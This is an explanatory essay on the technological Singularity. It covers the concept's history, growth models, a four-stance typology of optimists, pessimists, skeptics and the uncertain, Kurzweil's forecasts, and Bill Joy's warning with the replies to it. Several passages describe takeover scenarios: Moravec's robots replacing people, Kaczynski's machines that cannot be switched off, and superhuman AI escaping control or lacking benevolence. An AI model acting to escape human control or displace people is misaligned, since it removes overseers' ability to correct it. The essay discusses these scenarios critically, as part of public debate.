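# Optimists, pessimists, skeptics and the uncertain: how positions on the Singularity have been classified

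## What is the Singularity, and what are the four stances toward it?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control, usually because machines have become more intelligent than their makers. The idea builds on a broader claim, called accelerating change, that the rate of technological change is rising. A person can accept accelerating change and still reject the Singularity, since a process can speed up for a long time and then level off.

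Around 2000, the idea of the Singularity spread from a small circle of mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers to magazines and popular books, and observers began to classify the people who argued about it. One typology divides them into four groups by stance: optimists, pessimists, skeptics and the uncertain. A stance combines a belief about whether the Singularity will happen with a judgment of whether it would be good. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is the usual example of a pessimist, and the essayist and magazine editor Cullen Murphy is the usual example of a skeptic.

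### How the idea arose

The idea that history is accelerating predates the computer. In a chapter dated 1904, *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams described a mass that accelerates until it reaches a new equilibrium. The word "singularity" came later, in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam for his friend and colleague, who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

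Later writers have relied heavily on that one sentence, but it is Ulam's paraphrase and does not make clear which of the two men said what. It follows a worry of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science, so its subject is human life in general, and it does not mention thinking machines. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, so that no trend leads up to it. It is unclear whether either man meant the phrase in this technical sense.

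The British statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the idea of the Singularity with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". The argument shows that a better successor is possible, but not how much better each successor would be or how long each would take to build. If every generation brings a smaller gain than the one before, the process can stall not far above where it began.

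Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". He thought such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but might also make it redundant. His optimism depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

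Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, introduced the capitalized term "Singularity". Vinge (1993), in an essay now also titled *What is the Singularity?*, defined it by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He listed four ways this might happen: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might work so closely with computers that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware.

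Vinge expected a break, and not merely more progress, because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests adaptations by whether animals live or die. People can work through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be to people roughly what people are to other animals, and the old models of how the world works would no longer apply. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He also thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, that a superhumanly intelligent machine would not be anyone's tool.

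The popular debate followed within a few years. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a hopeful book based on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that evolving systems, including technology, improve exponentially because each stage speeds up the next. In April 2000 *Wired* published Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which the geopolitical analysis company Stratfor later described as a manifesto. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could drive humanity to extinction, and he proposed relinquishment, or giving up research into technologies judged too dangerous. Replies came within weeks. In November the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier published a different kind of dissent, *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier 2000), which criticized the believers themselves and named them "cybernetic totalists".

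One place that collected this debate was a website. John Smart, an American futurist, started SingularityWatch.com in 1999, and Edge's *John Smart*, a short profile, credits it as the first site to treat the accelerating pace of change across all disciplines. By the end of 2005 its address was accelerationwatch.com, the one given in Invitation to ETI's *Who We Are* (2005), which also credits Smart's free newsletter with more than 3,000 readers. Smart chaired a nonprofit, the Institute for Accelerating Change, apparently the same body as the later Acceleration Studies Foundation. The foundation dates itself to 2003 and ran three conferences at Stanford University between that year and 2005. (A set of lecture notes by a member of one of Smart's audiences, Chou (2003), in *Understanding the Singularity*, dates the institute to 2002.)

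Smart also wrote one of the early histories of the idea, *What is the Singularity?* (2001). He began with the casual conversations of Alan Turing and von Neumann and credited Good with perhaps the first clear published statement. He also covered Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, which he dated to 1964, a year too early. According to Smart, the general public met accelerating change in Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), and popular books on minds, nanotechnology and robots widened the audience in the late 1980s. Even so, he guessed that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the Singularity by 2001, mostly through the web. Smart wrote as a believer, and nearly all the writers he named had contributed to the idea, while the doubters appear as "some social theorists". But he did not follow Vinge on everything. He placed the event anywhere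 from 20 to 140 years ahead, depending on which expert one trusted, and he disagreed that what came after it must be incomprehensible to people now alive.

### What "acceleration" can mean

Writers on all sides of the debate used the word "acceleration", which covers processes that end in very different ways. Suppose a number, x, measures the level of technology, and that it is 1 today and growing at about 5 percent a year. Three simple rules fit that starting point.

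Under exponential growth, the level x rises by the same percentage every year: dx/dt = 0.05x, which gives x = e^(0.05t) after t years. Under logistic growth, the percentage shrinks as x nears a ceiling, here 100: dx/dt = 0.05x(1 − x/100). This produces the S-curve known from biology, where a population grows until it fills its habitat. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises in proportion to x: dx/dt = 0.05x², which gives x = 1/(1 − 0.05t).

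| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 2.55 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.2 | 11.0 | no value |
| 100 | 148 | 60 | no value |

The exponential curve doubles every 13.9 years, so it becomes enormous but has a finite value at every date. The hyperbolic curve takes ten years to double the first time, five the second, two and a half the third, and so on. Those intervals add up to exactly twenty years, so the curve doubles infinitely many times in that period and then reaches what mathematicians call a singularity, where it has no value.

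All three curves accelerate when measured by the amount added each year, though the logistic curve does so only until about year 92, when it passes its halfway mark. When measured by percentage growth, only the hyperbolic curve accelerates. The exponential curve grows at a steady 5 percent, and the logistic curve's percentage growth falls from the first day. Two people can therefore look at the same record and disagree about whether change is accelerating because one counts units and the other counts percentages. Technology as a whole has no agreed unit, and the choice of scale also matters, because an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

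The name "Singularity" does not match the best-known argument for it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the name to the point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and describes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as an exponential trend. An exponential has no such point. Kurzweil has also claimed that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, but even that curve is finite at every date. His date for the Singularity, 2045, must therefore come from something other than the curve's shape, such as the level at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. Newer uses of the word have the same problem. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that "we are now in the singularity" while describing the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping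 point. An exponential curve looks the same at every point, so its shape cannot single out a year.

In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), given at one of Smart's conferences, Vinge explained the name "Singularity" as an analogy with a place where a function loses some regular property, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". For example, the graph of |x|, the size of a number without its sign, falls in a straight line to zero, turns a sharp corner and rises again. Its value at the corner is finite, but the slope on one side can't be predicted from the slope on the other. Vinge's Singularity is likewise a place where the old rules stop working as a guide.

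Good's argument can produce any of the three curves, depending on values it doesn't specify. If each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and takes just as long to design, growth is exponential. If each also takes half as long, because its designers are twice as good, growth is hyperbolic and the doublings come faster and faster as a fixed date approaches. If the design work gets harder faster than the designers improve, growth levels off. Vinge wrote of successors arriving on ever shorter time scales, which suggests hyperbolic growth. So does the timetable that Smart showed at Stanford in 2003. According to Chou, it began with a thirty-year stage in 1990, followed by stages of twenty years, ten years and then shorter and shorter periods, until the Singularity at around 2060. Intervals that shrink in this pattern must end at some date, but that date is only as reliable as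 Smart's choice of stages.

An early practical objection concerns friction. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection on the economist Robin Hanson's website, pointed out that a simple "resistive term" removes any singularity, since nothing works perfectly. This is mathematically correct, but it helps the skeptic less than one might expect. With a ceiling of 100, the hyperbolic rule becomes dx/dt = 0.05x²(1 − x/100), and x no longer goes to infinity. It still climbs from 10 at about 18.5 years to 99 at about 21.6, so the ceiling would be little comfort to people living through those three years.

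It is also hard to tell early on whether growth is exponential or logistic. In year 20 the two curves differ by less than 2 percent, well within the error of any plausible measure of technology, but by year 100 the exponential is nearly two and a half times the logistic. Smart closed his Stanford lecture by asking what one would measure today to find out whether computation was on an S-curve or a J-curve. He thought that single technologies saturate but computing as a whole does not, because it moves to a new base each time. He counted five so far: mechanical parts, electromechanical parts, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Damien Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* contains the same premise, that exponential growth within any specific process is bound to saturate. A chain of S-curves, each taking off as the last one flattens, can add up to an exponential, but only as long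 as each new technology arrives on time.

### The four stances

Optimists and pessimists both expect dramatic acceleration. Optimists expect it to go well, while pessimists expect it to go badly unless people stop or redirect it. Skeptics doubt it will happen, whether or not it would be good. The uncertain think the evidence does not settle whether it will happen, when, or with what result. Kurzweil is the obvious optimist, but the scheme's reference points are Joy and Murphy.

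The origin of the scheme remains untraced. Smart is the natural candidate for having first put the four labels together, with Joy and Murphy as examples, because he ran his site to collect this debate, but the evidence is thin. His 2001 introduction does not sort anyone under the four labels or mention Joy or Murphy. His foundation does write of optimistic and pessimistic visions, but as outlooks that a good leader should hold in tension rather than as camps. The only suggestive evidence is in Chou's notes, where the link to Smart's biography is described as "Intrigued Skeptic", even though Smart had just put the Singularity at about 2060. This shows at most that people around the site were using labels of this sort, though a page of Smart's that is no longer available could still be the source. The scheme probably dates from April 2000 or later, because it includes Joy, who published his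 warning that month.

### Two questions, one after the other

The four labels are better understood as answers to two questions than as points on a scale of enthusiasm. The first is a question of fact, whether technological change will accelerate dramatically. Only people who answer yes go on to the second, a question of value, which is whether the result would be good.

```
Will technological change accelerate dramatically?
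|
+-- No, or probably not ................ SKEPTIC
|
+-- The evidence does not settle it .... UNCERTAIN
|
+-- Yes
    |
    Would the result be good?
    |
    +-- Yes ............................ OPTIMIST
    |
    +-- No, unless people intervene .... PESSIMIST
    |
    +-- The evidence does not settle it  UNCERTAIN
```

Optimists and pessimists are close together on this tree. Kurzweil and Joy both expect the Singularity and disagree only about whether it will be good. Murphy, a skeptic, disagrees with both because he denies that it will happen. Everyday speech hides this distinction, because "optimistic about technology" can mean either expecting a lot from it or expecting good from it.

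The uncertain include both people who cannot tell whether machines will ever design better machines and people who are sure they will but cannot tell whether humans will survive it. These two groups have little in common. Good is an example of the second. He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but he left open whether its value would be positive or negative. Vinge is even harder to classify. He allowed that the Singularity might not happen at all, though he plainly expected it. He asked himself how bad the world after it could be and answered "pretty bad", but elsewhere in the same essay he admitted to "rampant technological optimism".

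The tree classifies skeptics before it reaches the question of value, so it leaves out what they would want. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that if machines argued for their rights with originality, humor and wit, people would have to grant those rights, and that he would salute the new overlords if they then made humans obsolete. He adds that he shares Kurzweil's ethical sense but not his technological optimism. The label "skeptic" groups him with a person who thinks the Singularity is impossible and is glad of it. If new evidence changed both their minds about the facts, Aaronson would become an optimist and the other person a pessimist.

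The question of fact also depends heavily on the word "dramatically." Chaisson, an astrophysicist who studies how complexity has grown since the early universe, finds a wealth of data supporting accelerating change, but gives the approaching technological singularity no special rank among the transitions of cosmic history. Whether he counts as a skeptic depends on whether the test is that change is accelerating, which he accepts, or that the acceleration is dramatic, which he seems to deny.

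A tree of yes-or-no questions also has to round off degrees of belief. Suppose one person puts the chance of dramatic acceleration at 10 percent and the chance of catastrophe if it happens at 50 percent, while another puts them at 90 percent and 5 percent. The tree classifies the first as a skeptic and the second as an optimist. But the skeptic's overall probability of a catastrophe from this source is 5 percent and the optimist's is 4.5 percent, so they nearly agree on the risk that worried Joy.

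The question of value is also hard to classify, because a forecast can be mixed rather than simply good or bad. Tihamer Toth-Fejel, who answered Joy in May 2000, allowed that humanity might tame the galaxy if it worked hard and behaved well. But in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) thought it most likely that people would "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes". This fairly confident forecast of a mixed result is neither optimism, pessimism nor doubt about the evidence.

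Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, responded to the same article by Joy with a position that has elements of both optimism and pessimism. In *The End of the World*, he calls the threat real but describes himself as an optimist about the existence of solutions and countervailing forces, and he discusses the responsibility of computer scientists. He nearly fits the definition of a pessimist too, because it includes the words "unless people stop or redirect it". A pessimist who expects disaster unless people take care may agree about every danger and remedy with an optimist who expects people to take care and succeed, but they differ in how much they trust other people to act.

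## Why do optimists and pessimists disagree if both expect acceleration?

After Joy published his warning, he and Kurzweil often shared a platform, Joy as the pessimist and Kurzweil as the optimist, but Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy. Kurzweil recalled in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that a Nobel laureate on one panel dismissed Joy's fears, saying nobody would build self-replicating molecular-scale machines for a hundred years. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years was about right at the current rate of progress, but the rate doubles every decade, so the work would take only 25 calendar years.

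Joy had largely taken his forecast from Kurzweil, but the two men disagreed about how far people could control what was coming and whether the likely result would be a loss.

### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil applies the law of accelerating returns, in which each stage speeds up the next, to both life and technology. The first steps of life took billions of years, the new body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Then a species appeared that could make tools and record how it made them. Its first inventions, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years, but by 2000 a change on the scale of the World Wide Web took only a few years. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes better value.

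Kurzweil gives a small mathematical model of this for computing. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to V. This gives dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, at a rate n, and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to spending times V. The rule becomes dW/dt = k·e^(nt)·W, and its solution, starting from W = 1, is W = exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]. This is a "double exponential", a curve whose percentage growth itself rises exponentially. (The formula that Kurzweil prints for this case simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly. The slip is in his algebra, and his starting equations do give the curve he wants.)

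Like Smart, Kurzweil thinks computing as a whole keeps improving even when single technologies saturate. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. To show that the wider trend was older than Moore's law, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, covering the same five stages that Smart counted at Stanford. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years before 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next.

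To get dates, Kurzweil compared this curve with the computing power of the human brain. In 2001 he estimated that power at 20 quadrillion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. He added that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. For the software, he proposed copying the brain's design by scanning it in ever finer detail, eventually from inside with "nanobots", robots no bigger than a blood cell.

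In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity to come in 2045. He estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He also wrote that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, it is 1,024 times as high after a century. He probably got his figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The same shortcut gives the 25 years in his answer to the Nobel laureate, where a smooth rise gives 30. These differences matter much less than the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade at all.

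Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, so he does not expect machines to replace them. Nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries, keep it healthy, and connect it to computers outside. Biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, but the artificial part of a person's intelligence would double every year and do most of the thinking by the 2030s. Nobody would have to choose at any one moment to become a machine. Because the artificial part would also be based on the design of the brain, Kurzweil concludes that "our civilization will remain human".

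Kurzweil's answer is weaker for people who decline to merge. He expected superhuman minds to seem like "transcendent servants" to these people, and thought that meeting their needs would take only a trivial share of the minds' power. That would make generosity easy, but it would not provide a motive for it. Kurzweil found the motive in reverence for a biological legacy, so his forecast for unmodified people depends on their descendants continuing to feel that reverence.

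### What he has maintained since

Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in June 2024. In an interview that month with Science Friday, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he kept his dates of 2029 and 2045, though he thought human-level machines would probably arrive early. He recalled that when he first gave the 2029 date in 1999, experts at a Stanford conference agreed that it would happen but on average expected it to take a hundred years. In an October 2025 lecture, described in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he again gave 2045 and predicted that by about 2032 medicine would add a year to the lives of the most health-conscious people for every year that passed.

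The dates have moved much less than the claims attached to them.

| Year of statement | Computing needed to match a person (calculations per second) | Human-level machines | What happens around 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 20 quadrillion | Affordable hardware around 2023 | $1,000 of computing matches all human brains (2049) |
| 2005 | 10 quadrillion | End of the 2020s | A year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 |
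| 2024 | About 1 trillion | 2029, or sooner | People think partly in their own brains and partly in the cloud |
| 2025 | Not given | Not given | People have fully merged with AI, and their intelligence grows a millionfold |

In 2005 Kurzweil called the merger of people and machines "just the precursor" of the Singularity, which would come when unenhanced people could no longer follow technical progress. In 2025 he described the completed merger as the Singularity itself. He may consider the two descriptions consistent, but the later one is milder and easier to picture.

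Kurzweil has also changed how he describes the curve. In 2001 he stressed that his data did not form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, because the growth rate was itself growing. In 2024 he told Science Friday that they formed "an absolutely straight line", which means plain exponential growth. He said a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest count. That is about a 19-quadrillion-fold increase (he said 75 quadrillion), or a doubling every eighteen months. By these numbers, about seven dollars' worth of hardware already supplies the trillion calculations per second that he thinks a person needs. The wait until 2029 must therefore be for software, which his graph does not measure.

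### Moravec and the singularitarians

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected similar machines but did not think people would be safe alongside them. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes a passage from Moravec's book *Robot* describing how, within a few thousand years of North and South America becoming connected, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems wiped out almost all the southern marsupials. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people without attacking them. Robot-run industries would bid up the prices of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while", but the robots would eventually take their place.

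Joy called this a textbook dystopia, but Moravec did not offer it as a warning. In an earlier book, *Mind Children* (1988), he had presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and parents do not usually see being outlived by their children as a disaster. He is difficult to label because he predicted the outcome that pessimists fear but seems to have welcomed it.

Others wanted to bring the event about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, defining a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. Kurzweil later used the word in a weaker sense, for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Also in 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build such a mind,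 reasoning that the sooner it existed, the sooner disease, poverty and involuntary death would end. Within a few years, he still expected the event but had concluded that a superhuman machine would not be benevolent unless its makers knew how to make it so, and that nobody knew how.

### Joy's warning

Joy traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar at a technology conference in autumn 1998. He was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument from a panel Joy had missed. Kurzweil said people would become robots or fuse with them, but Searle said this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of the then unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines* to read.

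The passage in it that troubled Joy most was a quotation describing two futures in which machines can do everything better than people. In one, people let the machines make more and more decisions until turning them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else. The reader learns only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski wrote it. Kaczynski was the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought him criminally insane but could not dismiss the reasoning. When Joy raised such passages with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

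Until 1999, Joy expected Moore's law to run out around 2010. Then a physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical, and Joy concluded that by 2030 people would probably build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. So he became a pessimist partly because he came to believe the optimists' forecast. He had also learned from a career spent trying to make software reliable that people overestimate their ability to design things.

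Joy contrasted genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a self-copying machine can multiply. If it doubled every hour, it would pass a billion copies in thirty hours. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials, secret information and a large project. Joy thought the new technologies would eventually require only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause destruction on a scale that once only states could. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and the same work produced both useful and dangerous versions.

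Joy feared three dangers. A terrorist might design a plague that kills selectively. A laboratory accident might release "gray goo", tiny replicators that the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had warned could consume the biosphere. Robots might displace people even if nobody made a mistake. A ban on dangerous knowledge might help with all three, but a vaccine program or a law protecting human incomes would not.

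Joy used the history of the atomic bomb to show how a project can continue after its original purpose is gone. Scientists joined the project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some of them suggested stopping, but J. Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing, and Joy thought momentum explained this better than the reasons Oppenheimer gave. The physicists also went ahead with the first test after calculating a three-in-a-million chance that it would destroy the world. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, which never adopted the plan, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy saw the same momentum in his own field, driven by profit and competition instead of war.

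Joy proposed relinquishment, "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after rejecting other responses to the danger. Scattering into space would abandon most people, and those who left might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a shield, an immune system of defensive nanomachines, but Joy feared that any shield powerful enough to work could itself attack the biosphere. For relinquishment, he wanted inspections in laboratories and online, modeled on those in arms treaties, with new protection for trade secrets so that companies could tolerate being inspected. He also wanted scientists to take an oath to refuse dangerous work and report those who did it.

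His main precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because other countries and terrorists could easily copy whatever it invented, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. A great power can therefore give up a weapon out of self-interest, but it is hard to verify that others have done the same. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret program, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

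Joy's account of the danger makes his proposed remedy harder to apply. If destruction really requires nothing but knowledge, inspectors would have to watch nearly everyone who has it. Inspection becomes practical if destruction also requires expensive equipment and large teams, but then lone individuals pose less of a danger. Joy partly recognized this problem. He wrote that verification would need "an unprecedented scale" and would require people to give up some privacy and freedom, but he did not say how it could work against a small group determined to hide.

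### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's concerns and accepted relinquishment "at the right level", but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology is the latest stage of a trend toward smaller parts throughout technology, so there is no single project to cancel. He also argued that a ban would deny treatment to the sick and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which scientists give up specific designs. One such rule, from Drexler's Foresight Institute, would forbid machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another would require replicators to get their instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying their own.

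These rules are well suited to preventing accidents. A replicator that needs a server cannot turn into gray goo by escaping from a laboratory. The rules do much less against sabotage, since a terrorist would build a machine without the restriction. Kurzweil's warning about driving research underground also applies to his own rules, because banning one design leaves it to people who ignore bans. He replies that responsible scientists would still understand the field and could build defenses, which a broad ban would prevent. That is an advantage if the defenses work. He also wanted the police to use computer-assisted surveillance, so his plan would cause some of the same loss of privacy as Joy's.

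Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defenses work. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks, but antivirus software developed alongside them, and he estimated the damage at far less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. Joy had already noted that a computer virus can at worst disable machines and networks. Kurzweil replied that this helps his case, because people are more relaxed about viruses that don't kill and would respond far more vigorously to something that did.

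He is probably right about the effort, but his analogy is about average damage, and Joy was worried about the worst case. Suppose a defense stops 99.9 percent of attacks. The computer viruses that get through are a nuisance, but a single plague that gets through could kill millions of people. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Antivirus companies also learned from the viruses that got through, and learning from plagues in the same way would do far more harm.

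Kurzweil also wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations", and repeated the line in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. This is a good reason to expect that no company or country will stop alone, but it does not show that continuing is safe. Joy had already cited the same competitive pressure as part of the danger.

In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More doubted that anyone could enforce relinquishment. He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and that six billion people would not go along with Joy's plan. Adding coercion, he wrote, would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". But controls on nuclear weapons have not failed completely. Only nine countries have them eighty years after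 the first test, so imperfect controls can at least delay the spread of a technology. More's point about detection is harder to answer, because a laboratory is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that people lack the foresight to know which technologies to give up. In excerpts collected in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observed that people cannot agree even in hindsight on whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance. But relinquishing a technology requires only judging that it could cause a catastrophe, not judging its overall value, and that is easier to do for a contagious weapon than for the car. If foresight is as poor as Dertouzos believed, nobody can be confident that going ahead is safe either.

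### Whether society would respond in time

Within weeks of Joy's article, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published a different kind of reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). They accused Joy of "tunnel vision", of predicting a technology's future as though nobody would react to it. In the 1950s, futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists had predicted nuclear apocalypse. Both overlooked the protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbors that greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable in 1999 but faced boycotts by 2000. Brown and Duguid also thought that warnings like Joy's help prevent the outcomes they predict, and believed that Thomas Malthus's warnings about famine had done so.

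Their examples are less reassuring than they look. Neighbors can object to a nuclear power plant because it is large, expensive and visible, and a company that sells food needs willing customers. Neither pressure would restrain a terrorist with a germ. Two of the events on their list, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, were accidents, so part of the public's response came after the harm. The response had limits even with crops. Joy reported that more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn already contained genes from other forms of life.

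Brown and Duguid were also partly skeptics. They thought useful nanotechnology was probably decades away and that robots could not learn in any significant way. Language models, which learn from text and can discuss almost any subject, have made the second judgment outdated. But their point about society does not depend on that judgment, and Joy could have accepted much of what they said about society. Relinquishment is a social response to technology, and his article was meant to start one. The remaining question was whether ordinary politics would produce a response early enough without the new restraints he wanted.

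### What divides the two camps

One dispute is over whether defense can keep pace with attack. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. Kurzweil wanted "a few more stones on the defense side of the scale", and proposed to Congress a crash program for responding quickly to new viruses. Acceleration helps both attackers and defenders, so it does not by itself favor either view. The outcome depends on how many times a threat doubles before the defense arrives. A threat that doubles every day grows about a billionfold if the defense takes thirty days, and about 33,000-fold if it takes fifteen. But if attackers also learn to halve the doubling time, the threat again grows about a billionfold in those fifteen days.

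Kurzweil's favorite recent example only partly supports him. He told Science Friday that Moderna had used AI and simulated trials to choose its COVID-19 vaccine in two days. The design did take days, but testing and manufacturing took most of a year, while people were dying. Faster computers speed up the parts of a defense that consist of information, but do less for factories, clinical trials and public trust. Kurzweil expects simulated trials to remove much of that delay eventually, while Joy feared that an attack would come before the defense was ready.

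Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether people can control the course of technology. Kurzweil compares technological progress to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the whole follows reliable laws. Likewise, he argues, the failure of one company or project does not change the overall trend. On this view, people can make the details of progress safer but cannot choose whether it happens. The comparison fails on the point that matters to Joy, because governments, unlike molecules, can sometimes recognize a trend and agree to change it. Joy's own evidence, though, includes more failures than successes. He saw "no plan, no control, no brakes" but did not believe it was too late, a hope that depended on people behaving better than they had in 1946.

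Kurzweil and Joy would have a third disagreement even if they both knew exactly what was going to happen. Suppose that by 2100 electronic minds, copied from or grown out of human minds, run the world and almost no biological people are left. Kurzweil would see this as the next stage of human civilization. Joy thought a robotic existence would be nothing like a human one and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Hillis, quoted in Kurzweil's book, said he was as fond of his body as anyone but would take one of silicon if it let him live to 200.

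Facts about consciousness would settle part of this disagreement. If Searle was right that robots cannot be conscious, a person who gradually replaced their brain with circuits would at some point stop experiencing anything, and the merger would be a slow death that nobody noticed. If he was wrong, there would still be the question of whether the result was the same person. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a report on the 2024 book, describes Kurzweil's forecast of digital copies with a real person's memories and personality, and raises the question of whether such a copy would be that person or only an imitation. Even someone who accepts the copy as a person could think that the end of biological humanity is a loss, just as the death of a language is a loss even when its last speakers' grandchildren are thriving in another one.

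Optimists and pessimists disagree less about the probability of disaster than their names suggest. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of human extinction, alongside Kurzweil's view that humanity has "a better than even chance of making it through". Taken literally, Kurzweil's phrase allows a risk of almost 50 percent, which is higher than Leslie's minimum. Yet Kurzweil joked that people had always accused him of being an optimist. He sounded more confident by 2025, when he told an audience at MIT that the threats were real but that "we are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks".

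### From Joy to Yudkowsky and Soares

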